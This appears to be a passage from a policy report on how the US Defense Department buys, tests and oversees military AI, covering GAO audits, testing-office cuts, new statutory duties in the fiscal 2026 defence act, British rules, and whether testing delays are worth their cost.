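In an August letter released by Senator Warren's office (2026), members of both chambers' armed services committees asked Hegseth to reverse the cuts and restore the testing office's annual reports, which had disappeared from its website by 31 July. The reports were unclassified and were one of the few places where outsiders could check whether a weapon had passed. They also wrote that, as of May 2026, the department had given Congress no analysis justifying the reorganisation.

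### Buying systems that keep changing

In April, GAO's *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026) examined 13 AI purchases at four federal agencies. Four were military: the Air Force's chatbot NIPRGPT, the imagery-analysis part of Maven, a targeting aid for Army combat vehicles, and Project Linchpin, which supplies the Army with shared tools for building and testing AI.

The early history of Maven shows why requirements matter to an evaluator. The department first funded the programme without well-defined requirements because it wanted the new capability as fast as possible. After they had started buying, officials found that they could not hold suppliers to account for weekly deliveries, because the contracts did not specify what the deliveries had to achieve. They are now writing performance measures into the follow-on contracts. They also gave small contracts to several companies and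 tried out their products before committing to larger purchases.

Agencies often obtain AI as a continuing service rather than a finished product, as the Air Force did when it got help with NIPRGPT, so a single acceptance test at the start is not enough. Officials at all five agencies GAO interviewed (the four buyers and the Commerce Department) said they had difficulty choosing how to test AI before and after purchase. Staff at the government's standards institute told GAO that well-defined, universal tests for AI do not exist yet.

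The General Services Administration, a civilian agency that buys for the whole government, runs a platform with chatbots from several companies. It repeatedly puts leading models through the same tests, partly to see whether a new version justifies its often much higher price. A military headquarters could do this after each update.

The Pentagon, like the other three buyers, had no rule requiring officials to record what they learned from an AI purchase. If one team discovers that its chatbot contract gives it no right to see changes in the system prompt, the next team may still sign the same contract. The department agreed to fix this. Its July 2025 agreements with four leading AI companies fall outside the normal procurement regulations. This gives both sides flexibility, but GAO has found that agreements of this type risk reducing accountability and transparency. An Air Force respondent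 in the October survey complained that suppliers' proprietary models offered too little transparency about their data and algorithms.

### Tools and laws to close the gaps

The department's remedy for generative models is the same toolkit that helped displace the council's meetings. The toolkit can save project teams from devising their own checks, but only if they can use it. A Marine Corps respondent told GAO that Responsible AI tools were not available on classified systems, where much of the work on targets and plans takes place.

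In March 2026 the department also sought a reusable evaluation system. Reuse would save the most work where many units have the same task. If 50 headquarters want a model to summarise intelligence reports, one team could write the test cases and the software to run them, and the other 49 would add only their own recent examples. Specialists would still have to mark the open-ended answers after every update.

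In *The AI Acquisition Nexus*, Lieutenant Sean Courtney, a Navy engineering officer, describes how differing standards hinder the services from sharing results (Courtney, 2026). Each service decides for itself what counts as sufficient evidence in an assurance case, including how large a sample must be and which attacks the testers must try. If the Air Force has approved a model that predicts failures in aircraft engines, and the Navy wants to adapt it for ships' turbines, the Navy's testers don't even have to read the Air Force's case. They should still test the model on turbines, but with a common standard they could start from the earlier results.

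Courtney also notes that a security authorisation routinely takes three to six months in all three of the services he examined, which conflicts with Hegseth's 30-day limit for new models. The Barrier Removal Board can waive requirements case by case, but Courtney would prefer a standing certification with several tiers, which one service could accept from another by default. Certification seems the better answer, because a waiver removes a delay without producing any evidence about the model.

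Congress has gone further than the department by putting some of the missing duties into law. The defence authorisation act for fiscal 2026, signed on 18 December 2025, contains several of them, as Courtney summarises it:

- Section 1512 gave the department 180 days to write a policy on the security and governance of AI, covering threats such as tampered models and instructions planted in prompts.
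- Section 1513 requires a security framework for AI that builds on the department's existing cybersecurity rules.
- Section 1533 requires a team drawn from across the department, to be set up by June 2026, which must write standards for the performance of AI models, procedures for testing them and principles for their ethical use.
- Section 1534 requires "sandboxes", which are separate environments where people can try out AI safely.

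The Barrier Removal Board cannot waive these duties. Section 1533 comes closest to supplying the threshold that the 2020 principles lacked, since a performance standard can include one. The deadlines in Sections 1512 and 1533 both passed in June, and the public record does not make clear whether the department met either. NSPM-11 ordered work on standard test methods that same month, which overlaps with the work under Section 1533 and could lead to one shared standard or two competing ones.

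Section 904 of the act requires the secretary to request enough money for the testing office to do its duties. The members of Congress who wrote to Hegseth in August read GAO's audit as showing that the department was not complying. The section does not set a staffing level, so the department can argue that 45 posts are enough. The testing office was still analysing its workload in June.

GAO has separately urged changes to weapons-testing policies, such as involving testers earlier and testing in repeated short rounds. According to GAO, the department accepted seven of its 13 recommendations, partly accepted five and rejected one. The letter from Congress states that the department had not carried out any of them by 12 August.

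In June, a Senate committee approved rules on human judgement for the fiscal 2027 act, but the act does not appear to have become law by early December 2026.

### Britain, China and Russia

JSP 936, the British rulebook, sets requirements that an inspector could check. For a model that summarises intelligence, the inspector could ask which senior officer is answerable for it, whether a separate verification team tested it on the team's own data, and whether anyone repeated the old tests after the last update. The answers would show whether the unit had followed those rules, but not whether the summaries were good.

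No independent audit of British military AI comparable to GAO's appears to be public, so outsiders cannot tell how many British systems would pass one. The ministry's responsible officers can report on their own organisations, but that would be self-assessment.

No independent check on whether Chinese or Russian forces follow their own AI rules appears to be public either. Studies such as the one on ChatBIT describe what researchers have built but not what commanders require before relying on it. Chinese units may test their models thoroughly in secret, or hardly at all. The American record may look worse than others partly because Congress pays auditors to publish it. Officials who believe that rivals move faster by neglecting oversight may be right, but the public evidence cannot confirm it, which weakens their argument for haste.

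### Does checking cost more than it saves?

Hegseth wants the department to move faster. In a speech in January, quoted by NPR, he said that it worked "on staffing and committee cycles measured in months and years". If software could warn a convoy of an ambush, soldiers may die in every month that it waits for approval. An enemy who adopts useful tools sooner also gains an advantage that no later test can undo. The council that did not meet for more than half a year is, if anything, an example of the slowness he complains about.

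The auditors reply that troops adopt a system faster when they have grounds to trust it. The growth of GenAI.mil counts against the strongest version of this claim. More than a million people took up the platform while the Responsible AI Division had three staff, so most of them evidently did not wait for assurance before using it for office work. People may be less willing to rely on a tool when lives depend on it. The West Point cadets relied more on an adviser described as extensively tested, which gives the auditors some support, though such a description is useful only if it comes from credible testers.

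Whether a particular test is worth the delay depends on figures that neither side has published. Suppose the ambush software would save two lives a month and a proper test takes one month. Suppose there is also a 10% chance of a fault that the test would catch and that would otherwise kill 30 people. Skipping the test would then lose three lives on average and waiting would lose two, so the department should test. If the chance of such a fault were 5%, skipping the test would lose 1.5 lives on average, and the department should field the software at once. A commander could also give the software to a few convoys during the test, which would reduce the loss from waiting.

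Much of what GAO recommended in October does not involve this trade-off. A charter for the council and seven more staff would not delay any models, and project teams might finish their checks sooner with more people to advise them. The cuts to the testing office could delay weapons, because the law still requires operational tests for major programmes and fewer evaluators now oversee them. Hegseth's argument is strongest against approvals that take months and produce no new information about the system, such as one service repeating a security review that another has already done.
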